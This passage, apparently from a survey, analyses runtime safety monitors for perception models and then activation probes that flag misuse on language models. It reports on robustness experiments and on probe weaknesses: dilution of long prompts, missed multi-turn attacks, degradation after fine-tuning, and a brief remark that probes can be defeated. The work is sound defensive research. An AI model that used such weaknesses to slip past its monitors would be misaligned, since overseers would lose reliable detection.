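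Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the model's error rate. Dividing the safety gain by that error rate gives the monitor's detection rate. Dividing the availability cost by the share of correct answers gives its false-alarm rate. In the earlier example, the model is wrong on 1% of images, and the monitor has a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, so the safety gain is 0.9% and the availability cost is 9.9%.

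The general version drops the assumption that every error is equally dangerous. It assigns each situation a safety reward and a mission reward, and adds up the rewards from the present moment to the end of the run. Call the totals $R^S$ and $R^M$. With $f^*$ as a model that is always right, the measures become averages over the operating conditions:

$$\text{safety gain} = \mathbb{E}\left[R^S_{(f,m)} - R^S_f\right], \quad \text{residual hazard} = \mathbb{E}\left[R^S_{f^*} - R^S_{(f,m)}\right], \quad \text{availability cost} = \mathbb{E}\left[R^M_f - R^M_{(f,m)}\right].$$

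Unlike the simple version, this version allows for a negative safety gain, because the machine's reaction to an alarm may be more dangerous than the error would have been.

### The runway experiment

Dario and colleagues used the simple version for their runway detector, a small network called YOLOv5-n. They tested it on 2,212 synthetic images, each showing one runway, and counted an image as an error if the network missed the runway or drew a wrong rectangle. The network erred on 20.2% of the images, or about 447.

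The activation monitor, which builds boxes around the logits of correct detections, caught errors on 4.0% of the images (about 88), missed errors on 16.2% (about 358) and rejected correct answers on 6.6% (about 146). The ODD monitor (the approach-cone check) and the OOD monitor (the image-statistics check) ran before the network. The last column below is calculated from the others.

| Monitors in use | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Errors among accepted answers |
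|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2% | 0 | 20.2% |
| Approach cone | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Image statistics | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Activations | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| Cone and activations | 7.4% | 12.7% | 20.3% | 17.6% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

All three monitors together stopped nearly half of the errors, about 215 of 447, but they also rejected about 688 correct answers. As the last column shows, a flight computer that received only the accepted answers would still get a wrong one more than one time in six, compared with one in five without a monitor.

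Comparing the monitors with random rejection explains why. The activation monitor rejected about 234 images and caught nearly twice as many errors as the roughly 47 that rejecting the same number at random would have caught. The other two barely beat chance on these images. When the image-statistics monitor was added to the other two, 17.6% of the additional rejections were errors, the same as the error rate among the images those two had not rejected.

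The availability lost to the cone monitor reflects the test set as much as the monitor, because every image it rejected was outside the conditions for which the system was designed. An aircraft on a normal approach would stay inside the cone, so the monitor would reject few of its images.

The combined safety gain nearly equals the sum of the separate gains, which Dario and colleagues take as evidence that the monitors complement each other. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because three unrelated monitors that each caught about a fifth of the errors would also catch about half of them together. The result shows that the monitors overlap little, but not that each one catches the kind of error it was built for. The researchers conclude that the system's availability is still too low for safety-critical use.

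### When the monitor fails along with the model

The second experiment altered the same images with five kinds of corruption at three levels of severity. The aircraft's recorded position stayed the same, so the cone monitor could not detect the corruption. These four cases show how differently the other two monitors behaved. Figures are percentages of all images.

| Corruption | Model errors | Activations: caught | Activations: correct rejected | Statistics: caught | Statistics: correct rejected |
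|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise, heaviest | 81.6 | 4.7 | 8.5 | 81.6 | 18.4 |
| Brightness, heaviest | 60.5 | 20.4 | 9.8 | 60.5 | 39.5 |
| Fog, heaviest | 29.3 | 8.0 | 9.0 | 28.1 | 66.6 |
| Frosted blur, medium | 38.6 | 6.2 | 10.8 | 6.0 | 13.4 |

The first row shows Gaussian noise (random variation added to every pixel), the case described earlier, where the image statistics caught every error only by rejecting every image. Dario and colleagues consider such rejection acceptable because these corruptions are rare in practice. They recommend filtering out clearly degraded images first and using the activation monitor on the rest, because anything that disturbs the network also disturbs that monitor.

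That explanation is plausible but may be incomplete. Under the heaviest noise, the activation monitor rejected about 46% of the correct answers and only 6% of the wrong ones, so an alarm made it more likely that the answer was right. A monitor that had merely lost its signal would reject both at about the same rate. This is probably because the monitor checks the logits of each rectangle the network draws, so it has nothing to check when the network finds no runway and draws no rectangle.

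The same problem probably affected the ordinary images. The network's reported precision and recall imply about 480 missed runways but only about 260 wrong rectangles, so it apparently drew no rectangle on roughly 200 images. The runway is supposed to be fully visible inside the approach cone, so a one-line rule could flag a missing rectangle as an error without a more complex monitor. A missing rectangle is also less dangerous than a wrong one, because the flight computer can detect that it has no position.

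A second selection effect works in the same direction. The detector returns only rectangles with a confidence of at least 0.695, so the wrong ones it returns tend to have normal-looking logits.

The experiment is therefore good evidence against relying on a logit monitor alone, but weaker evidence against gray-box monitoring in general, because Dario and colleagues monitored only the logits layer and did not test an earlier one. Noise changes every pixel, and an earlier layer might well show it clearly, as earlier layers did for missed objects in laser scans.

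Image statistics do not always help either. Under medium frosted blur, which imitates a view through frosted glass, they caught fewer than one in six errors and rejected a larger share of correct answers than of wrong ones. With both monitors running, the system still accepted wrong answers on 27.5% of the images.

### From single images to whole runs

A monitor that performs well on individual images can be useless over a whole landing or drive, which involves thousands of images in a row. Guerin and colleagues demonstrated this in a driving simulator. In their scenario, a pedestrian steps out from between parked cars, and an emergency braking system stops the car if its detector reports a pedestrian in the danger zone. A monitor also stops the car if the image contrast drops too low or if detections appear implausibly from one frame to the next. They ran the scene 53 times with different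 image faults, such as smoke, sun flare and missing pixels.

Scored frame by frame, the monitor had a safety gain of 18.7%, a residual hazard of 6.0% and an availability cost of 6.5%. It caught three quarters of the detector's errors with what looks like a modest loss of availability. Guerin and colleagues also scored the same monitor on accidents. Without it, about 15% of the runs ended in a collision. The monitor prevented half of those collisions, but it also reduced the time the car spent driving by 80%.

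The two results are consistent because a stop ends the run, so one early false alarm loses every frame that would have followed. If false alarms occurred independently on 1% of frames, the chance of completing a run of 220 frames, the length used here, without one would be $0.99^{220}$, or about 11%. The accident figures are based on only about eight collisions, so "half" is a rough estimate, but the loss of driving time is too large to be due to sampling chance.

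Robots that act on language instructions have the same problem. OpenVLA, an openly available model with 7 billion parameters, turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements. *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (Mahato and Ren, 2026) left the model unchanged and trained a logistic probe on its activations to recognize the steps just before a failure. The experiments used five simulated manipulation tasks with 20 attempts each. Covering part of the camera image with a black rectangle cut the success rate from 57% to 17%, which gave plenty of failures to study.

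Within the failed runs, the best probe separated the last 15 steps before the failure from earlier steps with an AUROC of 0.972. A comparison method that slightly altered the image and measured how much the robot's actions varied did no better than chance, at 0.496. But when Mahato and Ren turned the probe into an alarm, it raised an average of 3.32 warnings per run on unaltered images.

Both numbers can be true because they measure different things. The AUROC measures how well the probe ranks steps within failed runs and involves no threshold. The alarm's threshold was the 95th percentile of the scores on unaltered runs, so about 5% of the steps in those runs exceeded it, however good the probe was. A warning begins after two consecutive crossings and lasts three steps, and warnings were active 2.63% of the time. These figures imply runs of roughly 380 steps, of which about 19 exceed the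 threshold. If these crossings are grouped together, they can easily produce three warnings.

Even within failed runs, few steps come just before the failure, so most of a probe's flags can be false. In a failed run of 500 steps, for example, 16 might belong to the window before the failure. A probe that flags 15 of those 16 and only 5% of the other steps separates the two groups very well, but 24 of its 39 flags are false. Mahato and Ren also report an area under the precision-recall curve of only 0.352, which is roughly the average share of flagged steps that are in the window before a failure.

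Some of the 332 warnings on unaltered images may have been justified, since the robot failed in 43 of the 100 runs with those images. But even if one warning in each failed run was justified, about 290 would remain unexplained.

The AUROC is probably too optimistic. The probe's training and test runs shared the same tasks, starting positions and random seed. The researchers describe the result as separation after the fact, not prediction on new runs. When they shifted the camera image instead of covering it, the same probe reached only 0.689.

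### Setting a threshold for an unknown threat

Mahato and Ren's threshold follows a common recipe: fix the false-alarm rate on normal data and accept whatever detection rate results. Conformal prediction, a statistical method for calibrating thresholds, turns the first half of this recipe into a guarantee. The engineer collects monitor scores for $N$ normal inputs that played no part in building the monitor, chooses a tolerable false-alarm rate $\varepsilon$, and sets the threshold at the $k$-th highest score, where

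$$k = \lfloor \varepsilon (N + 1) \rfloor.$$

With 999 scores and a tolerance of 1%, $k$ is 10. If the next normal input comes from the same source, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 ranks, so it exceeds the tenth-highest recorded score at most 1% of the time. This bound holds for any monitor and any distribution of scores. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) reports false-alarm rates of 0.6% to 1.1% in tests on artificial data with a 1% target.

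The guarantee doesn't cover errors or unfamiliar inputs, because the calculation uses neither. A monitor that produced random numbers would satisfy it as well as a good one. The guarantee also applies to each monitor separately, as *Conformalized Tree-Based Gradient Ensembles for Out-of-Distribution Detection and Plausible Recourse* (2026) notes for a filter that combines three detectors. If each detector has a false-alarm rate of 5% and any one of them can reject an input, the combination may reject up to 15% of normal inputs.

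An engineer can calibrate a robot's monitor on whole runs instead of single steps. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) describes a failure detector that measures each normal run's largest deviation from the average run and uses these deviations to set a threshold that varies over the course of the task. With a 5% tolerance, about one normal run in 20 triggers a false alarm, which is much closer to what an operator cares about than a false alarm on 5% of steps. The method needs no examples of failure. Its error rate is approximate because it omits the usual correction for the limited number of runs.

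Could examples of other dangers help to set a threshold for one that nobody has seen? Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, tested this on image classifiers. They built 24 monitors from three datasets, two network architectures and four scores (boxes, Mahalanobis distance, softmax confidence and energy). Each monitor then faced nine threats, including new kinds of objects, blurred or brightened images, and adversarial attacks. For each threat, the researchers chose the threshold using one of four sets of labeled images:

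- ordinary images only, including those the model got wrong
- ordinary images and examples of the threat to come
- ordinary images and examples of the eight other threats
- ordinary images and examples of all nine threats

The threshold worked best when the coming threat was known. Surprisingly, the eight other threats were no substitute, and adding them to a set that already included the right threat made the threshold worse. Dang and colleagues attribute this to the variety of the threats, since some produce strange images that the model still gets right, while others produce nearly normal images that it gets wrong. Mixing them spreads out the scores for both right and wrong answers, so the best threshold for the mixture doesn't fit any of the threats well.

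The result also depends on what "best" means. A popular measure is the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Suppose 60% of the images in the tuning set are errors. Rejecting everything has a precision of 0.6 and a recall of 1, for an F1 score of 0.75. A monitor that catches 60% of the errors with a precision of 0.9 scores only 0.72, so F1 favors rejecting everything. This happened in 116 of 864 experiments. The researchers therefore also used the geometric mean

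$$g = \sqrt{\text{detection rate} \times (1 - \text{false-alarm rate})},$$

which is zero for a monitor that rejects everything. Their advice for an unknown threat is to use ordinary images only and choose the threshold with the highest $g$.

This advice is sensible for comparing monitors but incomplete for a vehicle. The measure $g$ weights the detection and false-alarm rates equally, however rare errors are. A monitor with a detection rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 20% scores 0.80, while one with rates of 60% and 1% scores 0.77. The second monitor might be acceptable in a car, but the first certainly would not be.

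A stated limit avoids this problem. With *Monitizer*, the tool mentioned earlier for fitting monitors, a user can ask for the highest detection rate on blurry images that keeps at least 70% accuracy on normal ones. A vehicle would need a much stricter limit. The user still has to name the threat, and tuning a monitor for one threat changes how well it detects others. The best choice of monitor also depends on the threat. In tests on handwritten digits, a score based on gradients was the best of 19 at detecting Gaussian noise, with an AUROC of 0.89. On digits with inverted colors its AUROC was 0, meaning it rated every inverted digit as more normal than every ordinary one.

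A monitor tuned on both normal and difficult cases can produce impressive results when the difficult cases are known. *Taming Silent Failures*, a 2025 article on AI reliability, reports that a driving monitor tuned this way raised no false alarms in 100 normal scenarios and missed two failures in 100 challenging ones. But zero false alarms in 100 scenarios is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3% per scenario. The result also can't show how the monitor would handle a kind of failure its designers had not anticipated.

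### When the model improves

It is tempting to assess the model and the monitor separately and multiply the results. If a car without a monitor would crash $r$ times per kilometer and the monitor prevents a share $c$ of crashes, the monitored car crashes at a rate of

$$r(1 - c).$$

If $c$ were a fixed property of the monitor, every improvement to the model would make the car safer. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, tested this in simulation. They took five versions of a neural network that drives a car, saved at different stages of training, and ran each through 2,400 scenarios covering four levels of traffic. Every version had the same monitor, an emergency brake that used laser measurements and no machine learning.

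Compare the second version of the network with the fifth, the best one. In default traffic, the additional training cut the crash rate without the monitor from 0.50 to 0.29 per kilometer. The share of crashes that the monitor prevented fell from 76% to 57%. The two changes roughly cancelled out, leaving the monitored car with about 0.12 crashes per kilometer in both cases. With twice as many vehicles on the road, the result was worse:

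| Version of the network | Crashes per km, no monitor | Share prevented | Crashes per km, with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 0.69 | 75% | 0.173 |
| Fifth | 0.51 | 60% | 0.204 |

The better driver had 26% fewer crashes without the monitor but 18% more with it. It had learned to avoid many situations that the emergency brake could handle, and a larger share of its remaining mistakes were ones the brake could not handle. An engineer who measured the monitor with the second version and assumed the same performance for the fifth would have underestimated the crash rate by an average of 39% across all traffic levels.

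Terrosi and colleagues present this as proof that the effect can happen, not as an estimate of how common it is. Their cars crashed every few kilometers, far more often than any real product would. The monitor always made the car safer than it would have been alone, partly because it was allowed to brake only in the last two seconds before a known crash, so a false alarm could not cause an accident. With the monitor, the fifth version was safer than the first at every traffic level.

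The brake did not read activations, so the result does not carry over directly to gray-box monitors. An engineer would also have to refit an activation monitor for each new version of the network, which the experiment did not do with the brake. But refitting doesn't remove the underlying problem. If training eliminates the errors that look unusual inside the network, the remaining errors will look more like correct answers. Terrosi and colleagues' practical conclusion that the model and monitor need testing together after every change to the model therefore applies to either kind of monitor.

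### After the alarm

An alarm makes a system safer only if the system has something better to do than use the model's answer. Let $p$ be the probability that an answer is wrong given that the monitor has rejected it, $H$ the expected harm of acting on a wrong answer, and $F$ the expected harm of the fallback. If correct answers do no harm, reacting to the alarm pays off when

$$pH > F.$$

For the activation monitor in the runway experiment, $p$ was about 38% on ordinary images. Its alarms would be worth following only if the fallback were less than 38% as harmful as acting on a wrong runway position. Ignoring a single image easily meets this condition, because the next one arrives a moment later. Abandoning the landing is usually safe too, but less so when fuel is low.

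Guerin and colleagues give an example in which the fallback is poor. A drone that has lost its position looks for a place to land by classifying each pixel of a camera image into categories such as road, building or tree. A monitor re-examines the candidate zones at higher resolution and rejects any that contain a road or building. If no zone is left, the drone stops its motors and opens a parachute wherever it is. The monitor had a safety gain of 0.805 and a residual hazard of 0.195 when scored only on unsafe zones, but 0.108 and 0.212 when scored on where the drone actually came down. The first score ignores false alarms, which matter because rejecting a good zone can leave the drone with only worse ones.

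The classic solution is to switch to a simpler controller. Ferreira and colleagues note that this is hard to do for perception, because a controller often can't tell what is around it without machine learning. Most complex systems therefore brake or hand control to a human. A human may need several seconds to understand the situation, and stopping abruptly on a highway can itself cause an accident.

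Robots have even fewer safe ways to stop. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, notes that a legged robot frozen in mid-stride may fall over, and that cutting the power to an arm may make it drop its load. If human help will take longer to arrive than the remaining safety margin allows, the robot needs a safe way to wait. The alarm must also come early enough to act on, since detecting an anomaly after a car's last chance to brake doesn't protect anyone in its path. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends specifying, for each monitored condition, what the response is, when it must happen and who is responsible for resolving the event.

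When no single fallback is good enough, developers can prepare several. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) describes a ladder of four: stop, back up to the last state with a safe option, plan again with more alternatives, and call a human operator. Stopping relies on a braking maneuver that engineers have verified in advance for every state the robot may be in. This is a demanding requirement, and it may be impossible to meet for a walking robot. The paper also requires developers to report how often the robot uses each fallback alongside its collision rate, because a robot can keep that rate low by constantly stopping.

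Another approach is to repair the answer. Ferreira and colleagues list methods that remove haze from an image, switch to a backup sensor, or replace an uncertain choice between "car" and "truck" with "vehicle". These keep the system running, but most work only if the monitor identifies what went wrong, and a high score from an activation monitor doesn't show that. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) sets a stricter goal, a controller that keeps the vehicle safe despite perception errors while interfering as little as possible. The limit on interference is meant to rule out the trivial solution of always braking.

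Few studies of activation monitors test a fallback. Mahato and Ren tried three simple reactions to a warning (doing nothing for a moment, repeating the last movement and ending the run), but they don't regard any of these as a way to recover. The survey by Ferreira and colleagues describes one clear success, an experiment in which a neural network controlled a simulated aircraft as it taxied. The system combined four monitors, using several sensors, conventional image processing and a check on the input, and it prevented every case in which the network would have steered the aircraft off the runway. A taxiing aircraft moves slowly and can brake, so it has a safe fallback that a landing aircraft or a car on a highway lacks.

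## What changes when the monitored model is a language model?

When a monitor raises an alarm, a service built on a language model can fall back more easily than a car on a highway. It can withhold the reply or send the request to a slower check, and the delay usually harms no one. The monitor is typically a trained probe, much like those used on perception models. The language model's weights stay fixed, and in most designs the probe's only inputs are activations that the model already computes to handle the request.

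A perception monitor is meant to detect wrong answers, but a language model's correct answer can itself be dangerous, for example when the request is for attack software. Most probes on language models therefore predict a property of the content, such as whether a request is harmful or a text contains personal data. Some probes do predict correctness. Bakker and Louizos averaged a model's activations over the first 128 tokens (words or pieces of words) of its solution to a mathematics problem and predicted whether the final answer would be right. A standard probe reached an AUROC of 0.779.

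Labels are also harder to get. Researchers can compare a predicted rectangle with the true position of a runway, but whether a question about a software flaw comes from an attacker or a defender depends on intent, which the text may not reveal. Researchers either pay experts to label examples or have another language model write examples to specification, and much of the evidence below relies on such synthetic text.

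### From many tokens to one score

A language model computes a separate list of activations for every token. A prompt of $n$ tokens therefore gives a probe $n$ lists, $x_1$ to $x_n$, and the probe has to turn them into a single score. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, studied how to do this for prompts that ask for help with cyberattacks. They monitored Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model from Google, at a layer about halfway through the network. The simplest method is to average the token scores:

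$$f = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w \cdot x_j.$$

Suppose a monitor scores each of the ten tokens of a harmful request 5 and every other token −1. The average score is 2 in a prompt of 20 tokens but −0.94 in a prompt of 1,000, because the harmless tokens outweigh the request. Taking the highest token score avoids this, but a single odd token can then raise a false alarm, which is more likely in a long prompt. For their further experiments, Kramár and colleagues chose a design that averages the scores in a sliding window of ten tokens, using learned weights, and takes the highest window average. With equal weights, the harmful request scores 5 at either prompt length, while one stray token with a score of 5 raises its window only to −0.4.

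They trained the probes on short prompts and conversations, then tested them on much longer ones, made by surrounding a request with code from public repositories. The long harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The table compares three probes with two Gemini models prompted to classify the text. All figures are percentages.

| Monitor | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts rejected | Multi-turn attacks missed | Weighted error |
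|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, average of all tokens | 99.1 | 0.5 | 63.3 | 6.18 |
| Probe, highest token | 0.0 | 44.0 | 2.7 | 21.93 |
| Probe, highest window | 3.0 | 1.2 | 26.3 | 2.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, text | 55.4 | 0.2 | 27.4 | 3.71 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, text | 6.1 | 0.7 | 13.5 | 2.04 |

The weighted error in the last column combines results from nine test sets. It counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as much as a missed attack, because attacks are rare and the service must rarely block ordinary users. By this measure, the window probe performs almost as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash and costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run, since the model has already computed the activations. But the probe missed about twice as many multi-turn attacks, in which the harmful purpose emerges over several messages.

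The averaging probe may look worse than it should. Kramár and colleagues' linear probe had a median AUROC of 0.814 on public datasets, while an earlier implementation of the same kind of probe reached 0.944. They attribute the gap to training settings tuned for larger probes. But poor tuning probably doesn't explain the 99% miss rate on long attacks, because dilution should cause that failure in any averaging probe. Training on long prompts also solved the problem, with a weighted error of 2.38%, but it took 22 times the resources because the activations no longer fit in the chips' memory.

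A probe and a text classifier work better together than either does alone. In a cascade, the system accepts prompts with a low probe score, rejects those with a high one, and sends only those in between to the text classifier. Sending about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the lowest error. Even a cascade that cost a fiftieth as much as running Flash on every prompt had a lower error than Flash alone. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so the cost saving is better established than the gain in accuracy.

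Google has deployed misuse probes informed by this work in public versions of Gemini. The published experiments cover only prompts, not the model's replies. People can also train or prompt a language model in ways that defeat such probes, so good results on ordinary test data do not show that a probe will stop a determined attacker.

### Rules over named concepts

A probe for cyberattacks returns one number and no reason, and a new policy needs new training data. Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026), in *GAVEL*, split the target into 23 smaller concepts, which they call cognitive elements. Examples are "threaten", "build trust", "taxation" and "payment tools". Rules then combine the concepts with AND, OR and NOT. The rule for phishing, which means tricking people into giving up information or access, is

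$$\text{create content} \land (\text{click} \lor \text{provide} \lor \text{personal information}),$$

where "click" and "provide" stand for telling someone to click on something or hand something over.

Building the monitor takes three steps:

1. GPT-4.1 writes about 300 short texts for each concept.
2. The monitored model revises each text under an instruction to think about the concept while doing so, and the researchers record activations from a range of its middle and later layers.
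3. A small network learns to predict from these activations which concepts are present. It gives each concept its own probability, so several can be present at once.

The system marks a concept as present once its probability passes a threshold at any point in the conversation. It raises an alarm when the marked concepts satisfy a rule.

This partly answers the objection that nobody can write a sensible rule over individual neuron values. An operator can see that the concepts "threaten" and "taxation" together triggered an alarm, and can change the rule without retraining anything. The concept detectors are still learned from examples, so a readable rule is only as reliable as the detectors it uses.

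The rule for election propaganda requires only "create content" and "electoral politics", so an ordinary article about an election would satisfy it. When Rozenfeld and colleagues gave GPT-4 the same definitions and asked it to judge the text, it flagged 30% of the harmless conversations about elections, while the activation monitor flagged 1%. The monitor's result is better, but it suggests that the detectors respond to something narrower than the written rule describes, and an auditor who read only the rule would not know this.

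The main tests used Mistral-7B, an openly available model, and covered nine kinds of misuse, each with 100 harmful conversations and 500 harmless ones on related topics. GAVEL had an average AUROC of 0.99. An ordinary classifier trained on activations from the same nine kinds of misuse averaged 0.97, and Llama Guard 4, a text classifier from Meta, averaged 0.87. GAVEL flagged almost none of the harmless conversations, while the activation classifier flagged 7%.

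On two existing collections of everyday conversations, however, GAVEL raised more false alarms than the ordinary classifier. It wrongly flagged 8.8% of one and 0.8% of the other, while the classifier wrongly flagged about 3% and none. This matters because Rozenfeld and colleagues present precision as the main benefit of rules. One likely cause is that concepts accumulate over a whole conversation. If a user asks for an essay and later mentions a home address, "create content" and "personal information" are both present, even though they are unrelated.

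When the misuse was obvious, GPT-4 did about as well from the text alone as GAVEL, the activation monitor. Without the rule definitions, GPT-4 caught an average of 92% of the harmful conversations with almost no false alarms, while GAVEL caught 94% with a false alarm rate of about 1%. GAVEL did much better on medical advice that covertly promoted a particular service, catching 73% of cases compared with GPT-4's 24%. It also adds only 0.21 milliseconds to the 31.8 that Mistral-7B needs for each token.

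GPT-4.1 wrote both the training texts and the test conversations, so the detectors may have benefited from a shared style. On three outside benchmarks, with automatically generated concepts and rules, detection rates ranged from 76% to 98%. Rozenfeld and colleagues do not report false-alarm rates for these benchmarks, so it is hard to judge how useful the detectors would be.

### Reading the probe after an added instruction

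Another approach changes the point at which the probe takes its reading. To write each new token, a language model needs information about all the earlier ones, and it keeps this information in a working memory called the key-value cache. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, use the cache to put a question to the model without affecting its reply:

1. The model processes the user's request as usual and fills the cache.
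2. The system branches off a temporary copy of the cache and adds an instruction of 29 tokens, which tells the model to begin its response by classifying the input as malicious or benign.
3. The probe takes the activations at the last token of the instruction. The model does not write out a classification.
4. The system discards the addition, and the model answers the user from the original cache.

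The monitor changes neither the model's weights nor the reply the user receives, so the method fits Dario and colleagues' definition of gray-box monitoring. However, it does more than observe, because the probe uses activations that the model would not have produced without the monitor. It is closer to running a driving network a second time on a mirrored image. David and Fomin write that the monitor needs no separate run of the model. The model doesn't process the request twice, but it still has to process the 29 extra tokens.

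The method also needs more control than a passive probe does. An engineer who receives only a stream of recorded activations can't branch the cache. If a software fault left the instruction in the cache, the instruction would become part of the conversation, so the monitor could interfere with the model in a way that a passive probe can't.

David and Fomin tested three open models on nine collections of harmful prompts. For each collection, they tested a probe trained without it, which is a much harder test than holding back a few examples from every collection. They also tried an instruction in the same format that replaced "malicious" and "benign" with the meaningless labels A and B. The table shows averages over the nine collections, with the detection rate measured at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

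| Model | Measure | No instruction | Labels A and B | Malicious or benign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | AUROC | 0.897 | 0.934 | 0.936 |
| | Detection rate | 31% | 22% | 51% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | AUROC | 0.942 | 0.953 | 0.947 |
| | Detection rate | 30% | 34% | 35% |
| Gemma-4-12B | AUROC | 0.917 | 0.944 | 0.949 |
| | Detection rate | 18% | 35% | 42% |

The meaningless labels raised the AUROC about as much as the real ones, so most of the improvement in ranking seems to come from asking for a classification at all. An off-topic sentence about the ocean made almost no difference on Llama and gave a small improvement on Gemma. The real labels mattered at the strict threshold. On Llama, the meaningless labels A and B raised the AUROC by almost four points but lowered the detection rate at 1% false alarms. An engineer who compared the two instructions only by AUROC would have missed this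 difference.

The best average detection rate was 51%, so about half of the harmful prompts went undetected. David and Fomin did not run a text classifier on the same prompts. They cite earlier work in which a probe caught 43% of cases at the same false-alarm rate and the best separate language model caught about 55%, using roughly a million times as much compute as the probe.

### When the model changes and the probe does not

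Companies often update their language models, compressing them to save money or fine-tuning them for a new purpose, and may leave the probe unchanged. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) measured how such updates affect probes. He trained linear probes on two open models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal data, and requests the model should refuse as opposed to safe ones that merely sound dangerous. He then updated the models and retested the unchanged probes on the same examples.

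There were twelve updates. Five were forms of quantization. The other seven used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap kind of fine-tuning that leaves a weight matrix $W$ as it is and learns a small correction:

$$W' = W + BA.$$

If $W$ has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With the rank of 16 that Duan used, $B$ and $A$ together contain about 131,000. Duan tested three adapters, one trained for general instructions, one for safety, and one for removing personal data from text. Each was tested both as a separate addition and merged into the weights, which gave six updates. The seventh, QLoRA, trained a safety adapter on top of a quantized model.

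With six layers, five versions of each probe, and some quantized models unavailable, this gave 2,520 comparisons. A "large drop" in the table means the AUROC fell by at least 0.05, and "unusable" means it ended below 0.70.

| Update | Median change in AUROC | Large drops | Unusable probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization, 8-bit or 4-bit | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| Quantization, weights only | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
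| Quantization, weights and activations | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA, separate | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.75% |
| LoRA, merged | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.75% |
| QLoRA | −0.057 | 53.75% | 13.75% |

Quantization hardly affected how well these probes ranked examples, though it can badly disturb a nearest-neighbor search. Fine-tuning made their ranking much worse in nearly half of the cases. This is plausibly because quantization is meant to preserve what the model computes, whereas fine-tuning is meant to change it.

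How much the probes degraded also depended on what they were meant to detect. Personal-data probes had a large drop in 57% of cases, compared with 36% for harmful requests, 21% for high-stakes situations and 8% for refusals. The personal-data probes were the weakest before fine-tuning, with a median AUROC of 0.85, and some of the fine-tuning specifically changed how the models handled personal data. Small drops in AUROC could come with larger practical losses. For harmful requests, the median AUROC fell by only 0.024, but the detection rate at a 1% false-alarm rate fell by ten percentage points.

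The updated models usually still contained the information. In a sample of 42 cases, new probes that Duan trained on the updated models recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. The updates had moved the activations, so the old probes were measuring along the wrong direction.

Duan also tried to predict the losses before testing the updated model, using features such as the type of update, the layer, and how widely the probe separated its training examples. For types of update left out of the predictor's training, the rank correlation between predicted and actual losses was about 0.7, compared with 0.58 for the best simple table of averages. For a model left out of training, the predictor was barely better than the table. The predictor can help an engineer decide which probes to check first, but it can't replace testing them on the updated model.

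Repairing the probes required no new labels. Duan ran the same unlabeled prompts through the old and new versions of the model and fitted a map $A$ from the new activations to the old ones. The unchanged probe then received $A z'$ instead of the new activations $z'$. Of 216 cases, 111 needed repair, and the map repaired all of them. The test for success was lenient, requiring recovery of only half the lost performance, but the personal-data probes returned to about 0.86, essentially their original level. The method requires the old model or its stored activations on those prompts.

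A probe can keep the same AUROC and still fail in use if its old threshold no longer fits its scores. Suppose three harmless prompts score 0, 1 and 2, two harmful ones score 4 and 5, and the threshold is 3. If an update adds 1.5 to every score, the harmful prompts still rank above the harmless ones, so the AUROC is unchanged, but the third harmless prompt now scores 3.5 and triggers an alarm.

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, found this in real updates. They set the probes' thresholds for a 1% false-alarm rate and left them unchanged through 16 updates between public versions of language models, which gave 18 comparisons. The false-alarm rate at least doubled in ten comparisons and fell by at least half in one. In the worst case it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The AUROC never changed by more than 0.006, so every probe would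 have passed Duan's criteria.

Duan's repair often doesn't fix this problem. The false-alarm rate was still off target by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 of Shire and Kim's tests with one standard way of fitting the map, and in 13 of them with another. Running stored harmless prompts through the new model and resetting the threshold from their scores was simpler and worked better. In the nine comparisons from the first part of the study, this returned the false-alarm rate to its target without new labels. Resetting the threshold can't restore a probe's lost ability to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones, so an engineer may need to repair the probe first and then reset its threshold.

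A gray-box monitor does not change the model, but it is valid only for the version of the model it was built and tested on. Updating the model also changes the monitor's input, and the people making the update may not know that a monitor exists. Terrosi and colleagues advise testing a driving network and its emergency brake together after every change, and this advice applies at least as strongly to language models and their monitors.

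Bakker and Louizos offer a way to make a probe less dependent on one model. Their probe takes the angles between the activations for a new text and those for several hundred fixed reference texts, called anchors, instead of the raw activations. Two models whose neurons are arranged differently may still place similar texts at similar angles. Moving the probe to another model then requires only running the anchors through that model, with no labels. On average, transferred probes kept at least 85% of their AUROC above chance, which would turn 0.90 into 0.84 or better. The loss varied widely by task. AUROC barely fell on one set of science questions, but it dropped from 0.891 to 0.725 on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. A transferred probe would also need a new threshold set on the new model.
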